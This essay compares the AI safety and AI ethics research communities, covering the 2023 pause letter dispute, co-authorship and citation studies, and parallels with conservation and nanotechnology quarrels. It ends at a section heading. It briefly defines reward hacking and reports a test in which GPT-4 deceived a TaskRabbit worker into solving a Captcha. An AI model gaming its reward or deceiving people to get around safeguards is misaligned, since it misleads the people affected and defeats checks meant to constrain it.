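# How Rival Risk Communities Divide and Reunite, and What That Suggests for AI Safety and AI Ethics

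## The two communities that study AI's dangers

AI safety and AI ethics are two communities of researchers and advocates who study the dangers of artificial intelligence and press companies and governments to reduce them. People in AI safety worry mainly about losing control of highly capable systems, misuse of those systems, and catastrophe. People in AI ethics work mainly on injustice, accountability, and documented harm from systems already in use. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that both communities think technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously, and that both support many of the same policies. The two communities have still spent years in dispute.

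Each is a risk community, a group of researchers and advocates who share a view of a technology's dangers, along with venues, funders and standards of evidence. The idea is close to that of an "epistemic community", which Ahmed and colleagues apply to AI safety in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They mean a group with common values and methods of producing knowledge, and they looked for both in the field's web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Two people who hold the same opinion about a danger don't belong to the same risk community if they never read the same papers or apply to the same foundation.

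### Origins and venues

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear behind AI safety to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that machines might outgrow their designers' limits and come to dominate them. The field itself grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine that makes paperclips so single-mindedly that it uses up everything people need. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded an AI safety center at Berkeley in 2016.

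The paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these worries into problems engineers could work on. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit it with a research agenda of five problems. A system may cause unintended side effects, collect its reward without doing the task (reward hacking), do work that people cannot fully check, try dangerous actions while it learns, or fail when conditions differ from those of its training. Much of the field also draws on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where money does the most good, and on longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions now.

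AI safety researchers work largely outside universities, in companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind and in non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research. They put out much of their work as preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, or on two web forums, LessWrong and the more selective Alignment Forum. Speed is one reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, an age at the frontier of AI. (Transformer watches the field from close by: its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a leading funder of AI safety.)

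AI ethics grew out of research on biased algorithms and out of academic disciplines such as applied ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape technologies and live with them. Its researchers study fairness (for instance, whether biased data leads a system to treat some groups worse than others), accountability (who is responsible when a system causes harm), and transparency (whether people affected by a decision can find out how the system reached it). Their main meetings are two peer-reviewed conferences, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). By Roytburg and Miller's count, more than four in five collaborations stay within either AI ethics or AI safety.

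Neither name is a good one. Longtermism is itself an ethical position, as Bristow and colleagues observe, and biased software used by police is a safety issue for the people it harms. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simplest definition, on which any research that aims to reduce harm from AI counts as AI safety. That definition would include most of AI ethics, and they find that it doesn't match how AI safety researchers and organizations talk. There are also more than two camps, and many people agree with parts of both.

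In a 2023 commentary that OODA Loop excerpted, the linguist Emily Bender called the word "schism" ahistorical because it implies a whole that later broke apart. The history supports Bender's objection, since the two fields have different founders, disciplines and meeting places. The practical question for AI is therefore more whether the two groups can start to cooperate than whether they can reunite.

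### The pause letter and the reply

The dispute became much more visible in March 2023. On March 22, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the companies would not stop quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic media from real, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

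Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the open letter in consultation with Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI organizations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Other signatories first saw the letter when the institute asked them to sign it. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, and the institute eventually counted more than 31,000 signatures.

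A footnote supporting the opening claim, that AI can pose profound risks to society, lists twelve works, including Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a 2021 FAccT paper by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* criticized the environmental impact of ever larger language models and the biases such models absorb, and urged researchers to explore other directions. A "stochastic parrot" is the paper's term for a program that strings words together by probability, with no grasp of meaning. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru lost her post as co-director of Google's ethics team over the paper. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired her for refusing to take her name off the paper.

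So the institute was citing people who had argued against the rush to larger models two years earlier, one of whom had lost a job over it. The paper's four listed authors did not welcome the citation, and replied on March 31 through the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded. The summary of DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harm to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems" and tells regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices. The longer extracts in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* identify the harms as "worker exploitation and massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

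They did agree with some of the institute's proposals, including watermarking, which they noted they had proposed themselves in 2021 (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's sensible parts. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a similar complaint in Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023), objecting that a pause would do nothing about careless misinformation, unpaid use of artists' work or leaks of personal data. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), virtually all critics of the 2023 letters on AI risk shared that concern for present problems.

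### Framing, funding and legitimacy

Rival risk communities tend to fight over the same few things, and all of them came up in the exchange of March 2023. One is framing, or how each side defines a problem, its cause and its solution. For the institute, the problem was a race to build "powerful digital minds" that nobody can reliably control, and the cause was competition, with each company continuing because the others did. The Parrots authors thought that such minds were imaginary and that the real problem was exploitation. They saw the race as only a series of business decisions, which the companies had made for profit and could make differently.

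Bristow and colleagues find this disagreement about agency across the whole dispute. People in AI ethics hold developers responsible for what they build, while people in AI safety are more inclined to blame geopolitics and competitive pressure. If companies are racing as a business strategy, the remedy is to regulate them, but a truce may be enough if nobody wants the race. The institute's staff said they believed company leaders would like a pause.

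The two sides also used different kinds of examples. The institute's staff mentioned a test in which GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, the puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Information Age's *A strange ideology is behind the AI pause*, which sides with the Parrots paper, cites Robodebt, a scheme in which an Australian government department divided welfare recipients' yearly income by 26, compared the result with what they had declared for each fortnight, and unlawfully pursued them for the difference. The TaskRabbit case is worrying mostly because of what a more capable system might do, whereas Robodebt needed hardly any capability.

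The signatories were closer to the critics than all this suggests. The drafters had listed questions about propaganda and lost jobs before those about AI escaping human control. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, wrote to 143 people, most of them early signatories, and heard from 37. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not subscribe to the apocalyptic scenario. Their worries included misinformation, job losses and concentrated power. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. Thirty-seven volunteers in a student project cannot represent thirty thousand signatories, but their answers show that a signature was poor evidence of which camp a person belonged to.

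The dispute over the letter immediately turned to money. PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the institute's largest listed donor. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, one of the Parrots authors, complained of "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. The gift alone does not show that a donor shaped the text.

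Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another of the cited authors, had argued that present-day AI could worsen existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, by influencing decisions about climate or nuclear war. Dori-Hacohen also had a more direct grievance. Twitter, by then Musk's company, was about to charge researchers for data, and Dori-Hacohen told Reuters that this had already hurt the lab's work on misinformation. The wider complaint about resources has lasted. In 2025, *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*, a position paper from the civil society group AlgorithmWatch, said that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources". Some people in AI safety deny that there is an imbalance.

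Legitimacy, the acceptance by others that someone is entitled to speak and be heard on a risk, caused the most resentment. A citation lends some legitimacy, and the Parrots researchers objected to lending theirs. Tegmark replied that citing people implies only that they endorse the sentence that cites them. The signatures were also a problem, because pranksters had added false names, reportedly including the Chinese president's, before the institute tightened its checks.

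Harsher remarks questioned people's standing to speak at all. Mitchell said that ignoring present harms was a privilege some people do not have. Bender called some of the institute's claims "unhinged". Bristow and colleagues record that, in the longer quarrel, critics in AI safety have dismissed AI ethics concerns as "pet issues", and critics in AI ethics have called the fear of rogue AI pseudo-religious. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for arguments that mark off real expertise in this way.

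### What would count as cooperation

The institute's staff answered their critics on the same day, March 31. They listed discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers among their concerns, and wrote that present and future dangers "are not mutually exclusive challenges". The institute and its critics had both called for watermarking, even though their public statements opposed each other.

That is agreement without a coalition. A coalition is a set of separate groups that act together for a stated aim while keeping their own identities and goals. Each group has to decide to join, so a footnote cannot create one. Groups that merge give up their separate identities and pursue a single agenda. Groups that merely coexist work on the same technology, and may even want the same law, but do not act together.

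Suppose an AI safety institute and an AI ethics institute both want companies to report serious accidents. They coexist if each writes to the legislature separately, and they form a coalition if they sign a joint text while still disagreeing about which accidents are likely. Roytburg and Miller hope for something closer to a merger, a "coherent discipline" that joins the two fields, which would require much more than a coalition does.

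There are four competing views of the split and what to do about it. The first is that the two communities are competing for authority and money. The second is that they disagree about what the danger is. The third is that they should not ally, and the fourth is that they can work together without agreeing on reasons. People who hold these views disagree on five questions: whether attention to one danger reduces attention to another, whether unequal funding prevents cooperation, who gets accepted as an expert, whether one shared demand can hold a coalition together, and whether joint campaigns on AI have brought in the researchers themselves.

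Earlier technologies may help with these questions, and people in the AI dispute already use them in their arguments. As a precedent for its proposed pause, the Future of Life Institute cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on limits to experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different sources). The March 31 *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) also discussed the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition of 1945, in which scientists from the atomic bomb project argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning.

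Those precedents are mostly about whether scientists can restrain a technology. How rival groups of worried people treat one another is a separate question, and older cases are useful here because they have run long enough for consequences to appear. The useful ones come from nanotechnology, recombinant DNA, nuclear arms, climate, disaster planning, environmental justice (the campaign against loading pollution onto poor and minority neighborhoods), conservation and AIDS research. Each has a recorded split, and most have a recorded attempt at repair. Because the cases were chosen for these features, they cannot show how often such communities avoid a split, and they probably underrepresent failed attempts at repair, which are less likely to have left a record.

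## How separate AI safety and AI ethics researchers are

AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers rarely write papers together or discuss each other's work. Two studies, each of several thousand papers, support both claims, although some of their numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Whether the two groups hold distinct opinions is much less clear.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller found that more than four in five collaborations stay within one field. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine were general meetings on machine learning or language processing, and the others were FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "predictive policing". They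 kept any paper that matched at least one keyword, then used a language model to remove the many false matches. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller used the same keywords to label each paper. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and all others as mixed. Only 9.5% were mixed, and the rest split almost evenly between safety and ethics. The researchers labeled each author by pooling the scores of that author's papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1% joined two safety authors or two ethics authors.

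The finding that five in six ties connect researchers in the same group is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figure, that 51.0% of the researchers in the network were mixed and so belonged to neither group.

The 83.1% probably leaves out every tie to a mixed author. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' ties are to other safety authors, and that 68.2% of ethics authors' ties are to other ethics authors. If there were 100 ties between the two groups, those percentages would imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics. Those 491 ties are 83.1% of the 591 total, which matches the reported figure only if ties to anyone else are excluded.

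The headline figure describes the specialists. They are strongly separated, since only about half of their ties would stay within a group if they chose co-authors without regard to field. The other half of the network, the mixed authors, is harder to interpret. Some of them work in both fields, but one stray keyword is enough to classify an author as mixed, and people who publish more are more likely to have one. Only 9% of authors with a single paper are mixed. Some papers were also bound to match both keyword lists, because the safety list includes "AI transparency" and the ethics list includes "transparency".

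Roytburg and Miller checked their results against two null models, which are imitation networks that lack the pattern under study. The first kept every tie but reassigned the safety and ethics labels at random. The second kept the number of ties each author had but changed whom the ties led to. They ran each model a thousand times. If a number turns up as often in the imitations, the split between the fields isn't needed to explain it.

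The two fields are more separate than chance would predict, though by less than one might expect. Chains of five or fewer co-authorship links connect 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, against 21.5% when the labels are random. Such chains connect 23.6% of pairs of safety authors but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. A randomly chosen ethics researcher is therefore slightly more likely to be within five links of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. When chains of up to seven links are counted, the separation between the fields is no longer statistically significant.

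Roytburg and Miller also conclude that exchange between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. The 1% of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, the figure is still 52.9%, because a few highly connected researchers lie on most of the paths between any two groups in this network. Only about five percentage points are specific to safety and ethics. Rewiring the co-authorship ties lowers the share to 38.3%, but that drop reflects how AI researchers cluster in general.

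These findings also depend on what counts as safety. Roytburg and Miller count robustness (whether a system keeps working under unusual or hostile conditions) and interpretability as safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) sorted 69,290 papers from ten conferences and put work on the robustness and explanation of ordinary models in a separate category. Under this narrower definition, AI safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook AI ethics.

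Silva also found a wide gap in subject matter. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Silva set out to test whether AI safety neglects harm to Black people, and used a language model to assign each paper to exactly one class based on its title and abstract. Allowing only one class per paper hides mixed work and makes the two fields look more different, but it is unlikely to account for a gap as large as 11% against 78%.

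### How often they discuss each other's work

Co-authorship is a demanding test of whether the two fields are connected, because researchers can use or dispute the work of people they would never write with. The result also depends on which papers a study counts. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, the form in which AI safety researchers publish much of their work.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) dealt with both problems. Its ethics sample was all 1,775 FAccT and AIES papers since 2018. Its safety sample was 1,780 papers, including preprints, from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 for engagement and integration. Engagement is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration is how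 far it brings the concerns of both into one framework. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high and the rest as low gives four modes, shown here for the 3,536 papers with a full text.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
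| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Radical confrontation means rejecting the other field's framing outright. One ethics paper argues that people who fear losing control of AI assume it works far better than deployed systems often do. In compartmentalized coexistence, authors mention the other field's concerns alongside their own but don't discuss its positions. Critical bridging means working on a joint problem while being open about remaining disagreements.

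95.4% of papers were disengaged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tension, but their scores can't show whether anyone refused. A paper about finding circuits inside a neural network, or about errors in facial recognition, gets the lowest score simply because it is about something else. A comparison with how often researchers in other neighboring fields discuss each other would help, but the study doesn't include one. The study does show that explicit discussion is rare. Three quarters of ethics papers never mention AI safety, and 60% of safety papers never mention AI ethics.

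The two fields also differ in how they treat each other on the rare occasions when they meet. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, and safety papers are about twice as likely to coexist. Coexistence can be very shallow, though, so this doesn't necessarily mean that safety researchers are friendlier. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people may invoke the other community's concerns as cover while changing nothing in their own work. Bridging is rare on both sides, occurring in 38 safety papers and 21 ethics papers.

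To check how reliably the language model made these judgments, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 of the disengaged ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was a mediocre 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. The earlier figures are the better guide to reliability because the model's reasons had not yet influenced the human scores.

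The check was also uneven. If 3% of the papers the model labelled disengaged belonged in the three rare modes, those modes would be missing about 100 papers, and they hold only 163 in total. Most papers would still be disengaged, but the comparisons among the rare modes, which have 72, 59 and 32 papers, might change.

Researchers who take up the other field's positions write about values and governance, whether they are cooperating or arguing, and this pattern is still strong enough to take seriously. Normative and moral reasoning appears in about 31% of both bridging and confrontational papers, compared with 10% of disengaged ones. Reward modeling, the technique of training a system on human preferences, appears in 25% of bridging papers and 38% of confrontational ones, again compared with 10% of disengaged ones. A bridging paper might use reward modeling to ask whose values a system should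 follow, while a confrontational paper might deny that conflicting values can be combined into a single target.

Technical robustness is the opposite case. A fifth of disengaged papers deal with robustness and resistance to attack, yet none of the 59 bridging papers and none of the 32 confrontational papers do, even though both fields study the subject. For instance, both study what happens when a system is given data unlike its training data, but safety researchers measure the loss of performance and ethics researchers measure the loss of fairness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see such overlaps as opportunities to work on shared problems, but so far the two groups have mostly worked on them without talking to each other.

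### Whether there are two camps

Both studies began by sorting papers into safety and ethics, so neither could test whether that division was a mistake. Bristow and colleagues argue that the division is largely mistaken, because "Ethics" and "Alignment" (their name for the safety side) are stereotypes that people use in public argument. They say people's actual opinions vary on many questions, including whether intelligence can be quantified, whether recent AI is a step change, whether freely downloadable models are dangerous, and whether companies gain from talk of extinction. Many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype.

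There are other groups too, including security professionals, open-source developers and accelerationists, who want AI built faster. The division doesn't match political identity either, because both the left and the right include people who take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously and people who don't. Bristow and colleagues worry that repeating the stereotypes could make them true. As people sort themselves into two camps, fewer are left who can surprise their own side by agreeing with the other.

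This is a good argument against treating a person's camp as a summary of their opinions, but it doesn't show that the camps are imaginary. People could combine their answers in any way without actually doing so, and Bristow and colleagues identify one disagreement that drives many of the others. Researchers on the safety side generally expect that AI agents beyond human control will eventually be possible, while those on the ethics side mostly consider the possibility negligible for the foreseeable future. A researcher's position on this will affect their views on urgency, spending and regulation. A survey could show whether opinions actually cluster.

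Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found two worldviews, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Respondents who thought future systems would have no goals of their own also tended to think that people could always switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated.

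The evidence for two camps is thin, however. Only one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, about ten of them worked in AI safety, and there was no ethics group. People who held the "tool" view tended to want advanced AI sooner, a preference AI ethics researchers are not known for. Field also inferred the worldviews from correlations between answers, but answers can correlate even when people's views lie along a continuum, with most near the middle. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

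### The quarrel over "new conservation"

Conservationists have had a dispute of this kind, and a much larger survey followed it. In the 1980s the biologist Michael Soulé helped found conservation biology on the principle that species and ecosystems have value in themselves. *What is Conservation Science?* (Kareiva and Marvier, 2012) proposed revising the field's principles for a world dominated by people. It argued that conservationists should work where people live and cooperate with corporations. Peter Kareiva was the chief scientist of The Nature Conservancy, the largest and richest environmental organization in the world. Years earlier he had testified in court for limits on logging to protect the spotted owl, and had seen loggers at the back of the room with their children and placards reading "You care more about owls than my children."

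Soulé answered in a 2013 editorial that this "new conservation" aimed to replace the protection of biological diversity with economic growth or humanitarian work, and "does not deserve to be labeled conservation". His refusal to call it conservation is a clear example of boundary-work. He also listed the movement's institutional allies, including the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation. Soulé and three colleagues had published another critique earlier that year, and Kareiva and Marvier had replied in *Shared Conservation Goals But Differing Views* (2013) that the two sides shared their goals and should use natural and social science to decide which strategies worked best.

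The dispute grew more hostile. *The Battle for the Soul of Conservation Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Soulé joined the Harvard biologist E. O. Wilson and others in writing to the president of The Nature Conservancy to complain about Kareiva, whose views they called "wrongheaded, counterproductive, and ethically dubious". An article in a scientific journal compared Kareiva to a prostitute in the service of industry.

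In November 2014 the ecologists Heather Tallis and Jane Lubchenco, with more than 200 co-signatories, published an appeal in *Nature* to end the fighting. They asked for "a unified and diverse conservation ethic" that would accept moral, aesthetic and economic reasons for protecting nature. Tallis worked for The Nature Conservancy, which had a stake in the dispute. A week later Kareiva and Soulé appeared before some 600 young ecologists in Tacoma, Washington. Soulé told them, "We all want the same thing," and both men avoided discussing the dispute.

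In *The global conservation movement is diverse but not divided* (2019), Sandbrook, Fisher and colleagues checked whether something similar was true of conservationists in general. They asked 9,264 conservationists from 149 countries how far they agreed with 38 statements drawn from the dispute. Three underlying dimensions explained much of the variation in the answers: support for people-centered conservation, for protecting species and ecosystems on scientific grounds, and for conservation through markets and corporations.

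A follower of Kareiva should score high on people and markets and low on the science-led protection of nature, and a follower of Soulé should do the reverse. If most conservationists belonged to one side or the other, their scores would form two clumps. Sandbrook and colleagues fitted 126 statistical models to the scores, allowing for one to nine groups, and found no sign of separate clumps. Most respondents favored both people-centered and science-led conservation. Only 5.4% opposed the first and 2.3% the second. Markets were more divisive, with 28.1% opposed.

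Individual answers show the same thing. The Cambridge Conservation Initiative's *Conservationists share ‘core aims’ but clash over ways forward, study finds* reports that 84% of respondents believed corporations can be a positive force for conservation and 61% believed economic arguments for conservation are risky, so at least 45% believed both. In its summary, the University of Cambridge called the community "deeply split" over putting an economic value on nature. That is compatible with there being no camps, because people can be divided on each of several questions without the same people always being on the same side.

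Women, people trained outside the natural sciences, and people from Africa, Asia, and South and Central America were more in favor of people-centered conservation. The best-known figures in the quarrel were mostly senior North Americans, and their dispute was a poor guide to what the rest of the profession thought.

The same could easily be true of AI, and the varied motives of the people who signed the 2023 pause letter are some evidence for this. But conservationists shared a name and a professional society before they quarreled, and AI safety and AI ethics researchers never did, so conservationists' opinions are likely to be closer. The conservation survey also spread through mailing lists and social media, and drew too many highly educated people from wealthy and English-speaking countries. It measured opinions, whereas the studies of AI papers measured contact, and two groups can agree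 on a great deal without ever meeting. A comparable test for AI would put identical statements to people who attend FAccT and people who post on the Alignment Forum, then check whether the answers form clusters.

Such a test would need to ask respondents how much of one goal they would give up for another. The conservation survey did not ask this, although one of its most divisive statements concerned displacing people to make space for protected areas. Respondents could support both biodiversity and human development without ranking them. Sandbrook and colleagues point out that even moderate differences of opinion may produce very different priorities once people have to choose. An AI safety researcher and an AI ethics researcher might give similar answers to all 38 questions and still compete for the same grant.

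## First view: the split is a contest for authority and money

The first view is that competition for authority and money explains most of the hostility between AI safety and AI ethics. When people in one group call the other unscientific or uninformed, they are competing for both, whether or not they think of it that way. This view is based on Thomas Gieryn's account of boundary-work, which he developed from cases in Victorian physics, phrenology and Cold War secrecy.

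### How scientists mark off science

Philosophers and sociologists had long asked what makes science different from other kinds of thinking. Karl Popper answered that facts can refute a scientific theory, and Robert Merton that scientists follow special norms, such as organized skepticism. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, set the question aside because people separate science from non-science every day without an agreed answer. For example, school administrators include chemistry in the curriculum but not alchemy, and the National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics.

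Gieryn asked how people draw this line and what scientists gain from it. He found that when scientists describe science to the public, they emphasize qualities that a particular rival seems to lack. He compared this to how Watson's ordinariness highlights what is special about Sherlock Holmes.

His first example was John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when British scientists had few jobs and little money for research. The churches were an obstacle for Tyndall because they controlled much of education and claimed authority over nature. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid in 1871, clergymen credited the nation's prayers. Tyndall supported a proposal to have the country pray for one hospital and compare its death rates before and after, but nobody ran the experiment. Engineers were another obstacle because many Britons believed that self-taught mechanics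 had made the Industrial Revolution without help from science, and so saw little reason to fund research.

Tyndall described science as useful and based on observable facts when he argued against the clergy. When he argued against the engineers, he described it as theoretical, concerned with unseen causes, and worth having for its own sake, like Homer's *Iliad*. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but each suited the rival he had in mind. Praising science as culture also helped him with Prime Minister Gladstone, who often argued that industrialists could pay for research because they would profit from it.

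In Edinburgh in the early 1800s, phrenologists and anatomists both claimed to be scientists. Phrenologists judged people's characters from the bumps on their skulls, and their leading advocate, George Combe, had a popular reputation as a man of science. The city's anatomists objected that phrenology was too vague to test, that Combe had religious and political aims, and that only experts could judge claims about the brain, but Combe told his audiences to observe nature for themselves. When the philosopher William Hamilton measured brains and found the opposite of what Combe had predicted, Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one.

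Combe lost the contest. Edinburgh University turned him down for its chair of logic, the School of Arts barred phrenologists from its lecture halls, and he failed to get a phrenology section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Scientists adopted some phrenological ideas without accepting Combe as one of their own.

Gieryn's third example was recent when he wrote. Officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet military was exploiting American research, and in August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers scheduled for an optics meeting in San Diego. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied in a report that universities do basic research, which is of little direct use to a foreign army, and that the serious leaks came from equipment sales and espionage. Elsewhere in the report, the panel credited basic research with America's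 technological lead and hinted that it deserved more money.

Gieryn drew one use of boundary-work from each case. Tyndall was expanding scientists' authority into areas that others controlled. The anatomists were monopolizing authority by treating competitors as impostors. The panel was protecting scientists' autonomy by blaming outsiders for the harmful results of research. Gieryn added that scientists also use these arguments against other disciplines and specialties within science, so the theory can apply to two groups of AI researchers.

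He did not accuse anyone of bad faith. Science is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall could believe everything he said about it. Interests affected which true description he gave each audience.

In his later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), Gieryn paid more attention to those audiences. He argued that science gets its authority after claims leave the laboratory, when people in courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms have to decide whom to believe. They rely on what he called cultural maps, rough ideas of where science ends and ideology, faith or nonsense begins. The book returns to Tyndall and Combe and adds cases in which outsiders help draw the map, such as the US Congress separating natural from social science. In AI too, a legislator or donor who has decided that one community is serious and the other is not can give the favored community authority that other researchers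 would refuse it.

### Nanotechnology and its unwelcome prophet

All of this happened in the dispute over the dangers of nanotechnology. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the word in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", molecular machines that would build almost anything by positioning molecules exactly. Some could also copy themselves. Drexler expected enormous benefits, but warned that self-copying machines might escape control and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "gray goo". Like many people in AI safety, he promoted a technology while warning about its dangers.

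Public money came later, when the National Science Foundation began its first program devoted to nanotechnology in 1991 with about $6 million. By 2000 the federal government had a National Nanotechnology Initiative spanning several agencies. The New Atlantis (2004) reported that when lawmakers discussed the industrial potential of nanotechnology, they had Drexler's molecular manufacturing in mind, not the stain-free trousers that companies were making. Drexler's vision helped raise money for researchers who mostly worked on something else.

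His warnings were less helpful. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned in *Wired* that people might abuse such a powerful technology. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist and the initiative's leading scientific spokesman, replied in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that assemblers were impossible. He argued that placing every atom individually would require "magic fingers". Fingers made of atoms would be too fat to work in such a small space, and the atoms they moved would stick to them.

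The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, attributes Smalley's article to fear for government funding, but this is an opponent's account of his motives. Smalley also objected on chemical grounds, and that objection needed an answer whatever his motives.

Drexler replied to Smalley in an open letter in April 2003. That December, the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between the two men, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that assemblers would not need the fingers Smalley described, since they would bring reactive molecules together much as a cell's ribosomes do when they build proteins. Smalley answered that the cell's machinery works in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to make. Drexler said he had meant something more like a factory, with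 conveyors and positioning devices and no water. Smalley thought this ignored how chemical reactions work.

Smalley then turned from arguing about chemistry to arguing about whether Drexler was fit to speak to the public. He had been reading essays by school students, nearly half of whom assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and he told Drexler that "you and people around you have scared our children".

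Two days after the exchange appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law authorizing $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research. Congress had already passed the bill, so the exchange cannot have won the money for Smalley's side. His view had already prevailed in Washington. *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003), a blog post from that month, argued that government and business had adopted his view out of convenience rather than a careful comparison of the science, since nobody had to listen to people who worried about assemblers if assemblers were impossible.

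The funded researchers and their supporters also used Tyndall's method of describing one thing in two ways. Sparrow's *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious* (2007) found that enthusiasts presented nanotechnology both as a revolution and as a continuation of familiar technology. The first description attracts investment, and the second makes new rules seem unnecessary.

In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) studied the printed exchange between Drexler and Smalley and concluded that the two men did not create the controversy alone. They use the term "para-scientific media" for publications closely tied to scientific journals that also seek readers elsewhere. Drexler and Smalley each used *Chemical & Engineering News* to influence what nanotechnology would become, and the press used them to reduce a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposing views.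 The resulting controversy attracted readers and influenced policy and research. If something similar happened in AI, journalists and editors helped create the two camps that Bristow and colleagues call stereotypes.

### From runaway machines to toxic particles

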